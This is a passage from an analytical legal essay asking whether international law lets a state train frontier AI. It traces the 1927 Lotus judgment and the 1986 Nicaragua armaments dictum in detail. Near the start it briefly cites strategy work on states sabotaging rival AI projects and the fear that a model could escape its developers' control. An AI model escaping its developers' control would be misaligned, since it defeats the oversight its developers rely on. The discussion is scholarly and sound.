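# The Lotus Presumption, the Nicaragua Statement on Armaments, and Whether States May Lawfully Build Frontier AI

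## When does a state break international law, and why does that matter for AI?

The Lotus presumption is the idea that a state may act unless a rule of international law forbids it. Lawyers draw it from a 1927 judgment of the Permanent Court of International Justice in a dispute between France and Turkey. Nearly sixty years later, its successor, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), wrote in *Nicaragua v. United States* that only rules a state has accepted can limit its level of armaments (the "armaments statement"). Together, the two suggest that a state may build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the training runs that produce them, until it has accepted a rule against doing so. Testing that conclusion first requires understanding where international rules come from and what it takes for a state to break one.

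### State A, State B and a training run

Suppose a company in State A is about to train a new frontier model. The government of State B fears that the model could escape its developers' control, or that it could work as intended and give State A decisive power over its rivals. State B asks its lawyers whether State A has broken international law.

Governments have practical reasons to ask. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) start from the same two fears and describe states deterring one another by threatening to disable rival AI projects. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that bids aggressively for AI dominance can expect rivals to sabotage its project, through covert cyberattacks that degrade a training run or physical strikes on datacentres. They think the leading AI powers are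 already in this position, because sabotage is relatively easy. They note that the United States faced a similar temptation in the early 1960s, when it seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are less confident. They treat a "Threat of Sabotage" world as one of four possible futures and say thinking about it is at an early stage. They doubt that it would stay stable unless states had a clear view of one another's projects. All of these arguments concern strategy, and a threat can deter whether or not carrying it out would be lawful. But a state that wrecks a datacentre abroad will have to justify itself and will be tempted to argue that the other side broke the law first.

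### Where the rules come from

International law has no legislature. Article 38 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice requires the Court to apply treaties, custom and general principles of law, and lawyers generally treat these as the sources of international law as a whole.

Treaties are the simplest of these. A treaty binds the states that have joined it and, as a rule, no others. If States A and B had both ratified a treaty capping the size of training runs, State B's lawyers could start with its text.

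Customary international law consists of unwritten rules that bind states because states generally follow them and regard them as law. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts that codifies and develops international law, wrote the standard guide to finding such rules, *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018). A lawyer has to separately prove a general practice among states and *opinio juris*, the belief of states that the law requires or permits the practice. Neither is enough alone, so even a widespread practice is only a usage if it lacks *opinio juris*. In the Asylum case of 1950, the ICJ found so much contradiction and political expediency in how Latin American states had handled diplomatic asylum that it could discern no settled usage accepted as law.

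This test makes a new prohibition hard to prove, because states refrain from acting for many reasons, including cost and lack of interest. To establish that custom forbids some kind of training run, one would have to show that the states that abstained did so because they thought the law required it. Under the United Nations conclusions, the conduct of private actors can help in assessing what states do but does not itself create custom, so even a safety pledge signed by every leading AI laboratory would not be customary law.

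Lawyers mostly turn to general principles when treaties and custom don't answer a question. According to the International Law Commission's *General principles of law* (2025), such a principle exists only if the community of nations recognises it. It may derive from national legal systems or form within the international one. A standard example from national law is the principle that a final judgment settles a dispute. The Commission adopted the text on second reading in April 2026 (International Law Commission, *Daily Bulletin*, 2026). Principles of this kind are broad, so it would be difficult to derive a ban on training a particular model from one of them.

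### What a judgment is worth

Article 38 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice lists court decisions separately from those three sources, only as a "subsidiary means" of working out what the rules are. Under Article 59, a decision has "no binding force except between the parties and in respect of that particular case". The Permanent Court worked under the same rule. The Lotus judgment therefore bound only France and Turkey, and the Nicaragua judgment bound only Nicaragua and the United States.

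ICJ judgments carry great weight in practice because states plead them and later judges usually follow them. The International Law Commission's *Subsidiary means for the determination of rules of international law* (2025) concludes that courts may follow earlier decisions on similar points but normally do not have to. Under its draft conclusions, a decision's weight depends partly on the quality of its reasoning, the level of agreement among those involved, and how states received it. A decision also weighs more if it belongs to a line of concurring decisions, and less if later developments have overtaken its reasoning. Lawyers can test the 1927 Lotus judgment against each of these factors.

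A dictum is a statement of law in a judgment that was not necessary to the court's decision. International judgments are not ordinarily binding precedent, so a dictum differs from the rest of the reasoning only in how much weight it carries. It may carry less because judges may take less care over a point that does not affect the outcome, and the parties may never have argued it.

Some dicta still become influential. In the Barcelona Traction case of 1970, Belgium brought a claim on behalf of Belgian shareholders in a Canadian company and lost. The ICJ remarked in its judgment that states owe certain obligations, such as the prohibition of genocide, to the international community as a whole. The outcome did not depend on that remark, but the Court reaffirmed the idea in later cases and the Commission built on it. So calling a passage a dictum does not settle how much weight it has, which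 also depends on what courts and states later did with it.

### The two elements of a wrongful act

A state breaks international law when it commits an internationally wrongful act. Article 2 of the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001) defines this as an action or omission that is attributable to the state and breaches one of its international obligations. The Articles are not a treaty. The UN General Assembly received them in the Commission's *Report on the work of its fifty-third session* (2001) and took note of them that December, but this did not make them binding. Courts still rely on them. In 1997, in a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over dams on the Danube, the ICJ treated several of the Commission's draft conditions for necessity as customary law.

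The Articles cover the consequences of breaking an obligation, while the obligations themselves come from other law. Lawyers call the rules in the Articles secondary and the obligations primary. The Articles therefore contain no ban on dangerous AI, and this absence should not be read as permission. State B has to point to an obligation from a treaty, custom or a general principle that bound State A at the time of the conduct.

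However dangerous a training run is, it is internationally wrongful only if State A has violated an identifiable obligation. Damage to another state is not generally required. For example, a state that promised by treaty to enact a law and failed to do so is in breach even if nobody has suffered. The International Law Commission also does not require an intention to harm, unless the primary rule does. National law does not decide the matter either. A licence from State A's regulator for the training run is no defence internationally, and the company's violation of State A's own statutes does not by itself give State B a claim.

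### When a company's conduct becomes the state's problem

In the example, a private company does the training, so it is unclear whether the training can be attributed to the state. As a general rule, conduct is attributed to a state only if it is carried out by government organs or by people acting on their instructions or under their direction or control. The International Law Commission explains that the rule excludes private persons partly to limit responsibility to conduct that engages the state as an organisation, and to respect the autonomy of people who act on their own account.

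The threshold for control is high. In the Nicaragua case, the ICJ held the United States responsible for its own support of the contras, an armed force fighting the Nicaraguan government, but refused to treat everything the contras did as American conduct. The Court found that heavy subsidies and general dependence did not prove "effective control" of the operations in which the alleged violations took place. In 1999 the appeals chamber of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal preferred a looser test of "overall control" in the Tadić case, though that case concerned individual criminal responsibility.

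State ownership of a company does not make the company's conduct an act of the state either, unless the company exercises public powers or the state uses its ownership to bring about the particular result. State A could therefore subsidise the company's chips, buy its models and hold its shares without the training run becoming an act of State A. The run would be an act of State A if State A's defence ministry ordered it.

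Attribution is easier when a government operates an AI system itself. Nuno Marques, a legal researcher at Leeds Beckett University, argued in 2026 that AI-enabled cyber operations don't fall outside the law, because the acts of armed forces and other state organs are attributed to the state even when they exceed their orders. That rule follows directly from the Articles. Marques also argues that a state that deploys such systems assumes responsibility for their reasonably foreseeable consequences. This goes beyond the Articles, which leave the standard of fault to the primary rule at issue.

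State A can be responsible even when the developer is private, because a state's failure to act can itself be wrongful. After militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, the ICJ held Iran responsible because its authorities had failed to take appropriate steps to protect the embassy. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the Court held Albania responsible because it knew, or must have known, of mines in its waters and warned nobody. Neither ruling required the Court to find that private militants or unknown minelayers had acted for the state, because the state already had a duty to act and did nothing. By the same logic, a state's failure to regulate an AI company is wrongful only where international law required the state to regulate it.

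Duties of this sort are usually duties of due diligence, which require a state to take reasonable steps to prevent a harm but not to guarantee that it is prevented. A state can breach such a duty through carelessness. *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace*, published by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes the version for hazardous activities as an obligation to exert best efforts to minimise risk. The general law on due diligence is still developing. The International Law Commission took it up as a topic of its own in 2025, and its members debated a first report in June and July 2026, according to the Commission's bulletin. This is probably the more promising route for State B, which would have to show that State A owed a duty covering this kind of risk and neglected it, but not that State A controlled the company.

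### What State B would gain from a breach

State B has three possible legal grounds for acting against State A. One is a countermeasure, a non-forcible act that would normally be unlawful but that the law excuses because it responds to another state's earlier wrongful act. If State A were breaking international law, State B might, for example, suspend its obligations under a trade agreement to induce State A to comply.

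Retorsion is an unfriendly but lawful response, such as ending voluntary trade or cooperation. It breaks no obligation, so it needs no prior wrong.

Necessity can excuse a state for breaking a rule, but only when the state has no other way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent peril. The excuse can apply even if the state affected by the breach has done nothing wrong.

Only countermeasures depend on an earlier breach, so the answer to State B's question affects what it can lawfully do. If State A has committed a breach, State B could set aside some of its obligations to State A. Otherwise, State B is left with the unfriendly measures it could have taken anyway and an excuse that the International Law Commission expects to "only rarely be available".

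A state that takes countermeasures against a rival may itself be breaking international law if the rival turns out to have broken no rule. It may have to act on its own reading of the law, because the ICJ can hear a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. State B's lawyers will therefore want to identify a specific rule that State A has broken. State A's lawyers will probably cite the Lotus judgment and argue that State B has the burden of identifying that rule.

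## What did the Lotus judgment decide in 1927?

Just before midnight on 2 August 1926, the French mail steamer *Lotus*, bound for Constantinople, collided with the Turkish collier *Boz-Kourt* on the high seas off Lesbos. The collier broke in two and sank, and eight Turkish nationals died. The *Lotus* picked up ten survivors and reached Constantinople the next day. France and Turkey agreed on these facts in the Permanent Court of International Justice's *The Case of the S.S. Lotus* (1927), which Jeutner (2025) reprints in full in *The Aesthetic Authority of Law*.

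The officer of the watch on the *Lotus* was a French citizen, Lieutenant Demons. On 5 August the Turkish authorities asked him to come ashore to give evidence, then arrested him and Hassan Bey, the captain of the *Boz-Kourt*. The public prosecutor charged both men with manslaughter after the victims' families complained. Nobody suggested that either had meant harm. Demons objected that Turkish courts had no jurisdiction over him, meaning no authority to apply Turkish law to what he had done. The criminal court overruled him and on 15 September sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a fine of 22 pounds. Hassan Bey received a slightly heavier penalty.

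The prosecutor appealed, which suspended the sentence. France had been protesting since the arrest and wanted French courts to take over the case. Turkey answered that it did not object to sending the dispute to The Hague.

### The question the two governments asked

For centuries, foreign consular courts had tried foreigners in the Ottoman Empire under privileges known as the Capitulations. The Lausanne peace settlement of 1923 abolished this system. Article 15 of one of the Lausanne conventions required questions of jurisdiction between Turkey and the other parties to follow "the principles of international law". France argued from the drafting history that this phrase had a special, narrower meaning. The Court instead read it as ordinary international law, the same for Turkey as for every other state.

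In a special agreement signed in Geneva on 12 October 1926, the two governments asked the Court whether Turkey had acted in conflict with those principles by prosecuting Demons, "and if so, what principles". France also wanted 6,000 Turkish pounds in compensation for him.

This wording favoured Turkey from the start, because Turkey would win if the judges found no rule either way. France argued that Turkey needed a title to jurisdiction recognised by international law, while Turkey argued that it had jurisdiction whenever no principle of international law prevented it. The Court observed that the two governments had asked which principles, if any, the prosecution violated, rather than which principles would permit it.

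So France had to point to a prohibition, but this was not quite the burden of proof in an ordinary lawsuit, because the judges considered it their own task to find out what the law was. They searched precedents, writings and facts beyond those the parties had supplied, and found no principle that barred Turkey's prosecution.

### A freedom and a prohibition

The Court could have relied on the wording of the agreement alone, but it added that "the very nature and existing conditions of international law" led to the same way of putting the question. Its explanation, on pages 18 and 19 of the official report, is the source of the Lotus presumption.

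The Court reasoned that international law governs relations between independent states, so the rules that bind them come from their own free will, expressed in treaties or in usages generally accepted as law. It concluded: "Restrictions upon the independence of States cannot therefore be presumed."

The Court followed that sentence, which is often quoted alone, with a restriction. It wrote that the "first and foremost" limit on a state is that it may not exercise its power in any form in another state's territory unless a permissive rule allows it. Such acts are therefore prohibited by default, and the state that wants to act has to find the permission. Later in the judgment, the Court applied the same idea to ships, saying that a warship that came upon a collision on the high seas would act unlawfully if it sent an officer aboard the foreign vessel to take evidence.

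A state has more freedom within its own territory. France had argued that Turkey could not try a foreigner in Turkey for an act committed abroad unless a rule permitted it. The Court answered that international law contains no general ban on applying national law to people, property and acts abroad. It leaves states "a wide measure of discretion", which prohibitive rules limit only in certain cases. Other states can require only that a state stay within the limits international law places on its jurisdiction.

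If the passage's reasoning extends beyond jurisdiction, State A can invoke the discretion for a frontier AI training run in a datacentre on its own soil, but State B cannot invoke it for an operation inside that datacentre. If the operation is an exercise of State B's power in State A's territory, State B has to find a rule that permits it.

The Court also did not require a prohibition to name the specific activity. It wrote of "limits", "restrictions" and "prohibitive rules", and it examined on its merits France's argument for a broad principle that would have covered everything that happens aboard a ship on the high seas. If France had proved that principle, it would have won without any rule about collisions. A state defending an AI programme therefore can't rely on Lotus merely because no treaty mentions AI. It also has to address general duties that might apply.

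Such a state could cite one passage in reply. The Court remarked that if state practice showed no prohibition for collisions in particular, nobody would need to look for a more general restriction, because the finding would amount to a special permission. Clear practice on the specific activity could therefore displace a broader principle. But this requires evidence of how states have treated the activity, and for a new technology there may be little.

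### Why France's arguments failed

One of France's three main arguments was that a state may not prosecute a foreigner for an act abroad merely because the victim was its national. The Court declined to decide whether that was true, because Turkey had another basis for jurisdiction. The deaths had occurred on a Turkish ship, which the Court treated like Turkish territory for this purpose. Courts in many countries, including France, already regarded an offence as committed where its effects were felt, and the judges knew of no government that had protested against this.

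France also argued that only the state whose flag a ship flies may judge what happens aboard it on the high seas. The Court accepted that a ship is treated like its flag state's territory, but held that the state has no greater rights over the ship than over that territory. If a person in France fired across a border and killed someone, the state on the other side could prosecute. By the same reasoning, Turkey could prosecute an act aboard the *Lotus* that had killed people aboard the *Boz-Kourt*.

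France's remaining argument was that a special rule had developed for collisions. Criminal prosecutions by any state other than the flag state were rare, and France took this as tacit agreement that they were unlawful. The Court replied that rarity would only show that states had often abstained. There would be a custom only if they had abstained because they were "conscious of having a duty to abstain". This is an early statement of the *opinio juris* requirement.

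The few national decisions on collisions conflicted. French and Italian courts had even reached opposite results over the same collision, between the *Ortigia* and the *Oncle-Joseph*. The Court gave more weight to the governments' reactions. France had not protested when Italy tried the French captain in that case, nor had Germany when Belgium tried a German one. The judges thought both governments would probably have protested if they had believed the trials violated international law.

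The Court concluded that France and Turkey had concurrent jurisdiction. The alleged negligence took place on one ship and the deaths on the other, and there was no offence without both, so each state could exercise jurisdiction over the whole incident. Since Turkey had broken no rule, the Court did not need to decide on compensation.

### An evenly divided Court

The twelve judges split six to six, and President Max Huber's casting vote decided the case for Turkey. The even split reduces the judgment's weight under the International Law Commission's test, which considers the level of agreement among judges. The judges were slightly less evenly divided on the reasoning, because five dissenters objected more broadly than the sixth, the American judge John Bassett Moore. He dissented only because the prosecution was linked to Article 6 of the Turkish Penal Code, under which Turkey could punish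 foreigners for offences against Turks abroad.

The best-known summary of the Lotus presumption comes from a dissenting judge, Loder. In his *Dissenting Opinion by M. Loder*, he wrote that Turkey's case rested on the claim that international law permits everything it does not prohibit, so that "every door is open unless it is closed by treaty or by established custom". He wrote that the majority had accepted this claim and that it conflicted with the spirit of international law. The majority had not used those words, and had described a "principle of freedom" as one of two possible views of how far states may extend their criminal laws.

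Loder also started from the independence of states. If each state is sovereign, he reasoned, then no state's criminal law can reach what a foreigner does in another state's territory. He thought this followed from logic and needed no support from custom. He allowed exceptions, such as offences against a state's security or credit, but held that they had to be read strictly. He accepted that a state could try someone who shot a person across its border or sent a bomb there by post, because that offender, unlike Demons, intended the harm to occur there.

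In *Dissenting Opinion by M. Weiss*, Weiss was as committed to consent as the majority was. He held that international law came only from the agreement of all nations, and that nations had agreed that criminal jurisdiction stops at the border. On the high seas, which have no territorial sovereign, he held that the law of the flag applied instead. He accused Turkey of claiming a "universal, undefined, unlimited sovereignty".

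These dissents expose a gap in the majority's reasoning. Both sides thought that international law comes from the will of states, yet they drew opposite conclusions about what a state may do without specific permission. The majority asked whether states had agreed to limit Turkey, while Loder and Weiss asked whether they had agreed to let Turkey exercise power beyond its borders to France's detriment. Consent alone does not settle which question is right, because more freedom for one state can mean less independence for another. The same problem arises with AI if a training run in State A puts State B at risk.

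In *Dissenting Opinion by M. Altamira*, the Spanish judge Rafael Altamira argued that a state's freedom to impose its laws on foreigners depends on the express or tacit consent of other states, especially the one directly affected. Once they protest, the freedom ends and the act loses its legal basis, subject to the outcome of the dispute. If this were the general law, State B could put State A's training run in legal doubt by objecting to it. But Altamira was writing only about jurisdiction over foreigners, and the Court did not adopt his view even there.

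Altamira also feared that people would read the decision far more broadly than the judges intended, whatever provisos they attached. He thought a custom protecting the flag state might be forming, and that if so, the Court could have helped it emerge. Later events supported him on this last point.

### How treaties reversed the collision rule

States changed the rule on collisions within a generation. Serdy (2026) traces the change through three treaties: a 1952 Brussels convention on criminal jurisdiction in collisions, Article 11 of the 1958 Convention on the High Seas, and Article 97(1) of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Under all three, only the flag state of the ship on which the accused was serving and the accused's state of nationality may prosecute someone over a collision on the high seas. Demons was a Frenchman serving on a French ship, so Turkey could not have tried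 him under these treaties.

The usual explanation is that the shipping industry was furious at the judgment. In *常設国際司法裁判所Lotus号事件判決の再検討（1）*, a close Japanese-language re-reading of the judgment, Wani (和仁, 2026) finds no convincing account of why the anger was so strong or why only collisions received special treatment. Wani suggests a practical reason. The people accused after a collision are the people who navigate the ship, so arresting them can strand it, as a rapporteur of the International Law Commission warned in 1951. Captains who fear arrest might also avoid the nearest port and sail on in a damaged ship. The *Lotus* itself left Constantinople eight hours late because, according to France's written pleadings, the crew at first refused to sail without Demons.

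If Wani is right about the motive, the treaties are little evidence of what states thought of the Lotus presumption. They are compatible with it. The Court said that states had discretion until they accepted a limit, and noted that they were already working on conventions to narrow that discretion, which the collision treaties did. But a state that supported the treaties did not thereby endorse the presumption, since it could want a new rule on collisions whatever it believed about the law in the absence of a rule.

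Some of the judgment's reasoning on jurisdiction survived the treaties. In 2020 an arbitral tribunal decided the *Enrica Lexie* case, which arose after Italian military guards on an Italian merchant ship shot dead two Indian fishermen whom they had mistaken for pirates. The guards had no part in steering the ship, so the tribunal held that the shooting was not an "incident of navigation" and that Article 97 did not apply. It found that India and Italy had concurrent jurisdiction, much as Turkey and France had in 1927. Serdy calls this an implied confirmation of the Lotus reasoning. Csernus (2023), in *Might contain traces of Lotus*, finds heavy reliance on the judgment in both *Enrica Lexie* and the *Norstar* case, which the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea decided in 2019.

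### All state conduct, or only jurisdiction?

The centenary has brought lawyers back to the judgment. Lund, Leiden and Cambridge are running a joint research programme on it until the end of 2027 (Lund University, *The Lotus Project*). *Refracting Lotus* (Max Planck Institute for Comparative Public Law and International Law, 2026), by the organisers of a conference planned for February 2027, treats jurisdiction as the judgment's conceptual core. Training an AI model is not an exercise of jurisdiction, so State A's lawyers can rely on the judgment only if the Court meant it to apply beyond jurisdiction.

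They have some support in the text. The sentence about restrictions concerns the "independence of States" in general, and the Court derived it from the nature of international law without mentioning courts or criminal law. Loder, who took part in the case, understood the majority to have adopted a rule for the whole of international law.

In the rest of the passage, the Court gave two reasons for this wide discretion, both about jurisdiction. States had adopted very different rules about the reach of their laws without complaint from other states, and many national courts would be paralysed if they had to find a universally accepted rule before hearing a case. Neither reason obviously applies to weapons or computing.

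Serdy separates a Lotus "principle", that whatever is not prohibited is permitted, from a Lotus "rule", that after a collision each flag state may prosecute if part of the offence took place on its own ship. Serdy defends the 1927 result using the rule alone and says this does not require accepting the principle. On this view, the court did not need its broad statement about restrictions to decide the case, so the statement would be a dictum.

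The Court itself gave an argument for that view. It said the outcome would be the same whether international law generally allowed states to extend their criminal laws abroad or generally prohibited it with exceptions, because even in the second case someone would first have to prove that the general prohibition existed.

Wani doubts this, with good reason. States other than the flag state had seldom prosecuted after collisions, so there was too little practice to establish a permissive rule. If the Court had started from prohibition, Turkey would have lost. The Court therefore needed to choose a starting point to decide the case, at least for jurisdiction over acts abroad. It did not need to choose one for everything else that states do, which is the part of the judgment State A would be relying on.

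Wani also notes a sentence that many quotations of the judgment leave out. The Court said that France's view would be tenable if international law contained a general prohibition with specific exceptions, and then found that on this subject it did not. Wani takes this to mean that the starting point can differ between fields, and that treaties and custom determine which one applies. The modern law on the use of force starts from a general prohibition and allows exceptions such as self-defence. With weapons used in war, states have mostly done the reverse and banned particular types, such as chemical and biological weapons.

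On this reading, citing Lotus alone cannot settle whether an AI programme is legal. A lawyer would have to show which starting point states have adopted for the activity. If they have adopted neither, the question is whether sovereignty leaves states free to act by default, and Wani's first instalment leaves open whether the 1927 Court held that it does.

Even under the broad reading, State A could be free to train a model and still be responsible if the way it did so breached a separate obligation. Serdy calls it an absurd misreading of Lotus to treat the absence of a prohibition as a positive right that excuses whatever follows. Serdy adds that states are subject to far more prohibitions now, direct and indirect, than in 1927.

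## What did the Nicaragua judgment say about armaments in 1986?

If the Lotus judgment covers only jurisdiction, State A's lawyers will need another authority and will probably turn to the International Court of Justice's *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986). In paragraph 269, the Court wrote that international law has no rules limiting a sovereign state's "level of armaments" except those the state has accepted "by treaty or otherwise". This sentence is more relevant to an AI programme than anything in Lotus because it concerns what a state may possess. But it is one sentence in a judgment of 292 paragraphs, and the Court wrote it in response to a legal argument that neither side had made.

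### How the Court came to discuss Nicaragua's army

The Sandinista movement led the revolt that drove President Anastasio Somoza from power in July 1979. The United States gave the new government economic aid but stopped in 1981, citing reports that Nicaragua was helping to arm guerrillas in El Salvador. It then financed, trained and armed the contras, and in early 1984 people in its pay laid mines in or near Nicaraguan ports. Nicaragua sued the United States that April.

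The United States lost its argument that the Court had no jurisdiction. In January 1985 it called that ruling "clearly and manifestly erroneous" and withdrew from the case. It filed no pleading on the merits and sent nobody to the hearings in September. Even with one party absent, Article 53 of the Court's Statute required it to satisfy itself that Nicaragua's claims were well founded in fact and law, so the judges considered justifications that the United States had never put to them.

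In the earlier phase of the case, the United States had pleaded only one justification, collective self-defence on behalf of El Salvador, Honduras and Costa Rica. The Court rejected it by twelve votes to three. It then turned to a formal finding by the US Congress of 29 July 1985, which linked American support for the contras to complaints about Nicaragua's government, including that Nicaragua had built up an army "beyond the needs of immediate self-defense". The United States had already called on Nicaragua in 1983 to cut back its arms build-up, as the American judge notes in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Schwebel* (Schwebel, 1986).

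In paragraph 257 the Court asked whether anything in Nicaragua's conduct "might legally warrant counter-measures by the United States". State B is asking much the same question about State A's training run.

### From broken promises to militarization

The Court began with Nicaragua's alleged commitments. In 1979 the incoming government had told the Organization of American States (OAS) that it planned to hold free elections and respect human rights. The Court saw no obstacle to a state binding itself on such questions, since a state free to choose its electoral system is also free to accept limits on that choice. But it read the 1979 documents as a political pledge that was not intended to create a legal obligation. Even a binding promise would have been owed to the OAS, so the United States could not have insisted that Nicaragua fulfil it. Judge Ago had some doubts about this in his separate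 opinion, because he could not see why the OAS governments would have withdrawn recognition from Somoza without a solid guarantee of what would replace him.

The Court dealt briefly with ideology and alliances, finding that a state does not violate customary international law by adhering to a doctrine and that no customary rule stops it from co-ordinating its foreign policy with another state.

The Court treated human rights differently, accepting that Nicaragua had obligations but objecting to how the United States claimed to be enforcing them. It said Nicaragua could not violate human rights with impunity, even if it had made no commitment to the OAS. But Nicaragua had joined human rights treaties with their own monitoring bodies, which had visited and reported, and the Court did not accept mining ports as a way to protect human rights.

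The last allegation the International Court of Justice considered was that Nicaragua's military build-up was excessive and proved its aggressive intent, as the United States claimed. The Court declined to rule on this, calling it "irrelevant and inappropriate" to do so, because no rule limited a state's armaments unless that state had accepted it. If no rule limited the army, Nicaragua could not have breached one by enlarging it, so the United States could not justify countermeasures on that ground. State A would make the same argument about its training run.

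### What the words cover

Congress had complained about the size of an army, and "level of armaments" fits size better than kind. A lawyer could therefore read the sentence as covering only quantities, which would leave open whether unwritten law can outlaw a whole type of weapon. Another lawyer could reply that a ban on a type sets its permitted level at zero, so it needs the state's acceptance as much as any other limit does. The text doesn't settle this, and the answer could matter for AI because a rule might cap the computing power a state uses for training or might ban models with particular dangerous abilities. This assumes that frontier AI is an armament, which is a separate question.

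The words "accepted by the State concerned" set a stricter test for when a rule binds a state than the equivalent passage in Lotus. In 1927 the Permanent Court traced binding rules to treaties and to usages *generally* accepted as law, while the 1986 sentence refers to acceptance by the particular state whose arms are in question. Taken literally, it would leave one state free of a limit that all the others had accepted.

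"By treaty or otherwise" means that a state can also accept a limit without a treaty, for example by a unilateral promise. In 1974 the Court held that France was bound by its public statements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. State A could likewise limit its training runs by announcing a cap, if it intended the announcement to be legally binding. The Court's treatment of the 1979 pledge suggests that a list of government aims would not be enough, even if it were formally sent to an international organisation. "Otherwise" may also include custom, which is the harder case.

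In paragraph 291 the Court also praised the Contadora process, in which Colombia, Mexico, Panama and Venezuela were mediating between the Central American governments. The negotiators had made considerable progress on texts about arms control and reduction, and on mechanisms for verifying them. Judge Lachs noted in his separate opinion that their latest meeting, in May 1986, had still not produced the treaties.

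The Court added that the principle was "valid for all States without exception", which includes states that their neighbours consider dangerous. It did not adopt Congress's test of what a country needs for its immediate self-defence, under which each government would judge a rival's arsenal by its own estimate of the rival's needs. States can still agree to unequal limits. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, recognises five nuclear-weapon states and forbids the weapons to every other state that joins. It does not bind India, Pakistan or Israel, which never joined.

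The Court also did not say in this sentence that states have a right to arm. It said in paragraph 258 that every state has a "fundamental right" to choose its political, economic and social systems, whereas in paragraph 269 it said only that there were no limiting rules.

### Holding or dictum?

State A's lawyers would prefer the sentence to be part of what the Court decided. They could argue that the Court had to rule out every possible justification before finding against the United States. If excessive armament had been a breach, it might have given the United States a justification. The sentence is also more than a passing remark, because the Court gave the absence of a rule as its reason for dismissing the militarization argument.

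The result would almost certainly have been the same without the Court's statement on armaments. The Court had already ruled, in paragraph 249, that a wrong less grave than an armed attack could not justify the United States' use of force to intervene. So even if Nicaragua's arsenal had been illegal, the United States would still have acted unlawfully by mining Nicaragua's ports and attacking its oil installations.

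The Court also did little to draw attention to the sentence. None of the sixteen points in the operative part, where the judges vote on the outcome, concerns the level of armaments. The headnote lists a state's right to choose its "political system, ideology and alliances" but does not mention arms. The International Court of Justice's unofficial summary of the judgment, *Case Concerning the Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua*, places the passage under "other grounds" mentioned in justification of American conduct. The Court observed in paragraph 266 that the United States had always confined its legal case to self-defence and had complained about Nicaragua's politics and alliances only in a political context.

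The sentence is therefore best treated as a dictum, or at most as an additional reason for a conclusion the Court had already reached. The label matters little, because neither a holding nor a dictum would bind State A or State B, and the sentence's weight comes from its reasoning and its reception.

The Court's statement on armaments is weakly reasoned. The Court cited no treaty, state practice or earlier case to support it. By contrast, when the Court discussed the principle of non-intervention, it examined declarations and resolutions that both countries had supported, and asked whether recent foreign interventions had changed the rule. Nobody argued against the statement on armaments either, because the United States had withdrawn from the case and Nicaragua had no reason to contest a statement in its favour.

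The judges voted only on the operative points, so it is difficult to say how many agreed with the sentence. The International Court of Justice (1986) published seven separate opinions and three dissents with the judgment. Judges Singh, Lachs, Ruda and Elias do not discuss paragraph 269 in their opinions. The long legal part of Schwebel's dissent has headings on self-defence, intervention and the law of war, but none on limits to armaments. Oda (1986), in *Dissenting opinion of Judge Oda*, argued that the Court could not properly decide the dispute in the first place. This silence is weak evidence of agreement, because a judge may ignore a sentence that seems unimportant.

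Lachs gave disarmament and the "balance of power" as examples of fields where legal notions still depend on subjective evaluations. If a state sued over the balance of power, he wrote, the Court would have to "reflect very seriously" before taking the case. This helps explain why the Court thought it inappropriate to assess Nicaragua's army, but it does not show that no rule existed.

In the 1996 nuclear weapons proceedings, some states relied on the sentence, but the Court reported their argument without endorsing it.

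### Can custom bind a state that never agreed?

Customary law normally binds states that have never expressly accepted it. Under the International Law Commission's 2018 conclusions, a state escapes a new customary rule only if it is a "persistent objector", meaning that it objects clearly while the rule is forming and keeps objecting afterwards. On a literal reading of paragraph 269, however, a state that stayed silent would not be bound by a customary rule limiting armaments.

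The Court gave no reason to treat custom differently for armaments, and it applied the ordinary theory of custom elsewhere in the judgment. It held that the bans on force and intervention bind states as custom, separately from any treaty, and it found *opinio juris* partly in how states had responded to General Assembly resolutions. The more natural reading is that "otherwise" includes custom and that a state's silence while a rule forms counts as acceptance. On that reading, the Court was reporting that no customary limit on armaments existed in 1986, and one could still develop later.

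Chemical and biological weapons are a good test of the Nicaragua statement on armaments. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned their use in war, but states did not ban possession until the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. Nearly every state has joined both conventions, but a few, including Egypt and North Korea, have not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention.

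If one of those few states built up a stockpile, then on the literal reading of paragraph 269 it would break no rule by having the weapons unless it had accepted a limit in some other way. On the ordinary view of custom, the stockpile's legality would depend on whether an unwritten ban on possession has formed. The evidence for a customary ban on *use* is strong, and the International Committee of the Red Cross included one for each type of weapon in its 2005 study of customary humanitarian law.

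A customary ban on possessing chemical weapons is harder to prove. Most of the states that destroyed their stockpiles were carrying out a treaty, so their conduct is little evidence of whether they thought custom required it too. As more states join a treaty, fewer remain outside it whose behaviour could show what custom requires. The Court held in 1986 that a treaty rule and a customary rule with the same content can exist side by side, but the customary rule still has to be proved.

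In 2012, Syria's government acknowledged having chemical weapons while it was still outside the Chemical Weapons Convention. After a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people in August 2013, Syria joined the treaty, and the Security Council ordered it in resolution 2118 not to make or keep chemical weapons. The Council condemned the attack as a violation of international law but did not describe Syria's earlier possession of the weapons that way. The order and the lack of condemnation are consistent with possession having been lawful until then, but they don't prove it, because the Council can also order a state to do what the law already requires.

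For the leading AI powers, the choice between these readings may matter little in practice. Under either reading, a state that objected early and consistently to a customary limit on frontier AI would not be bound by it. Courts also give particular attention to the practice of the states most affected by a rule, so a limit would be very unlikely to become custom while the governments of the main AI developers opposed it. The readings give different results for a state that stays silent while a customary rule forms and later starts a large programme of its own.

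### Disarmament by order of the Security Council

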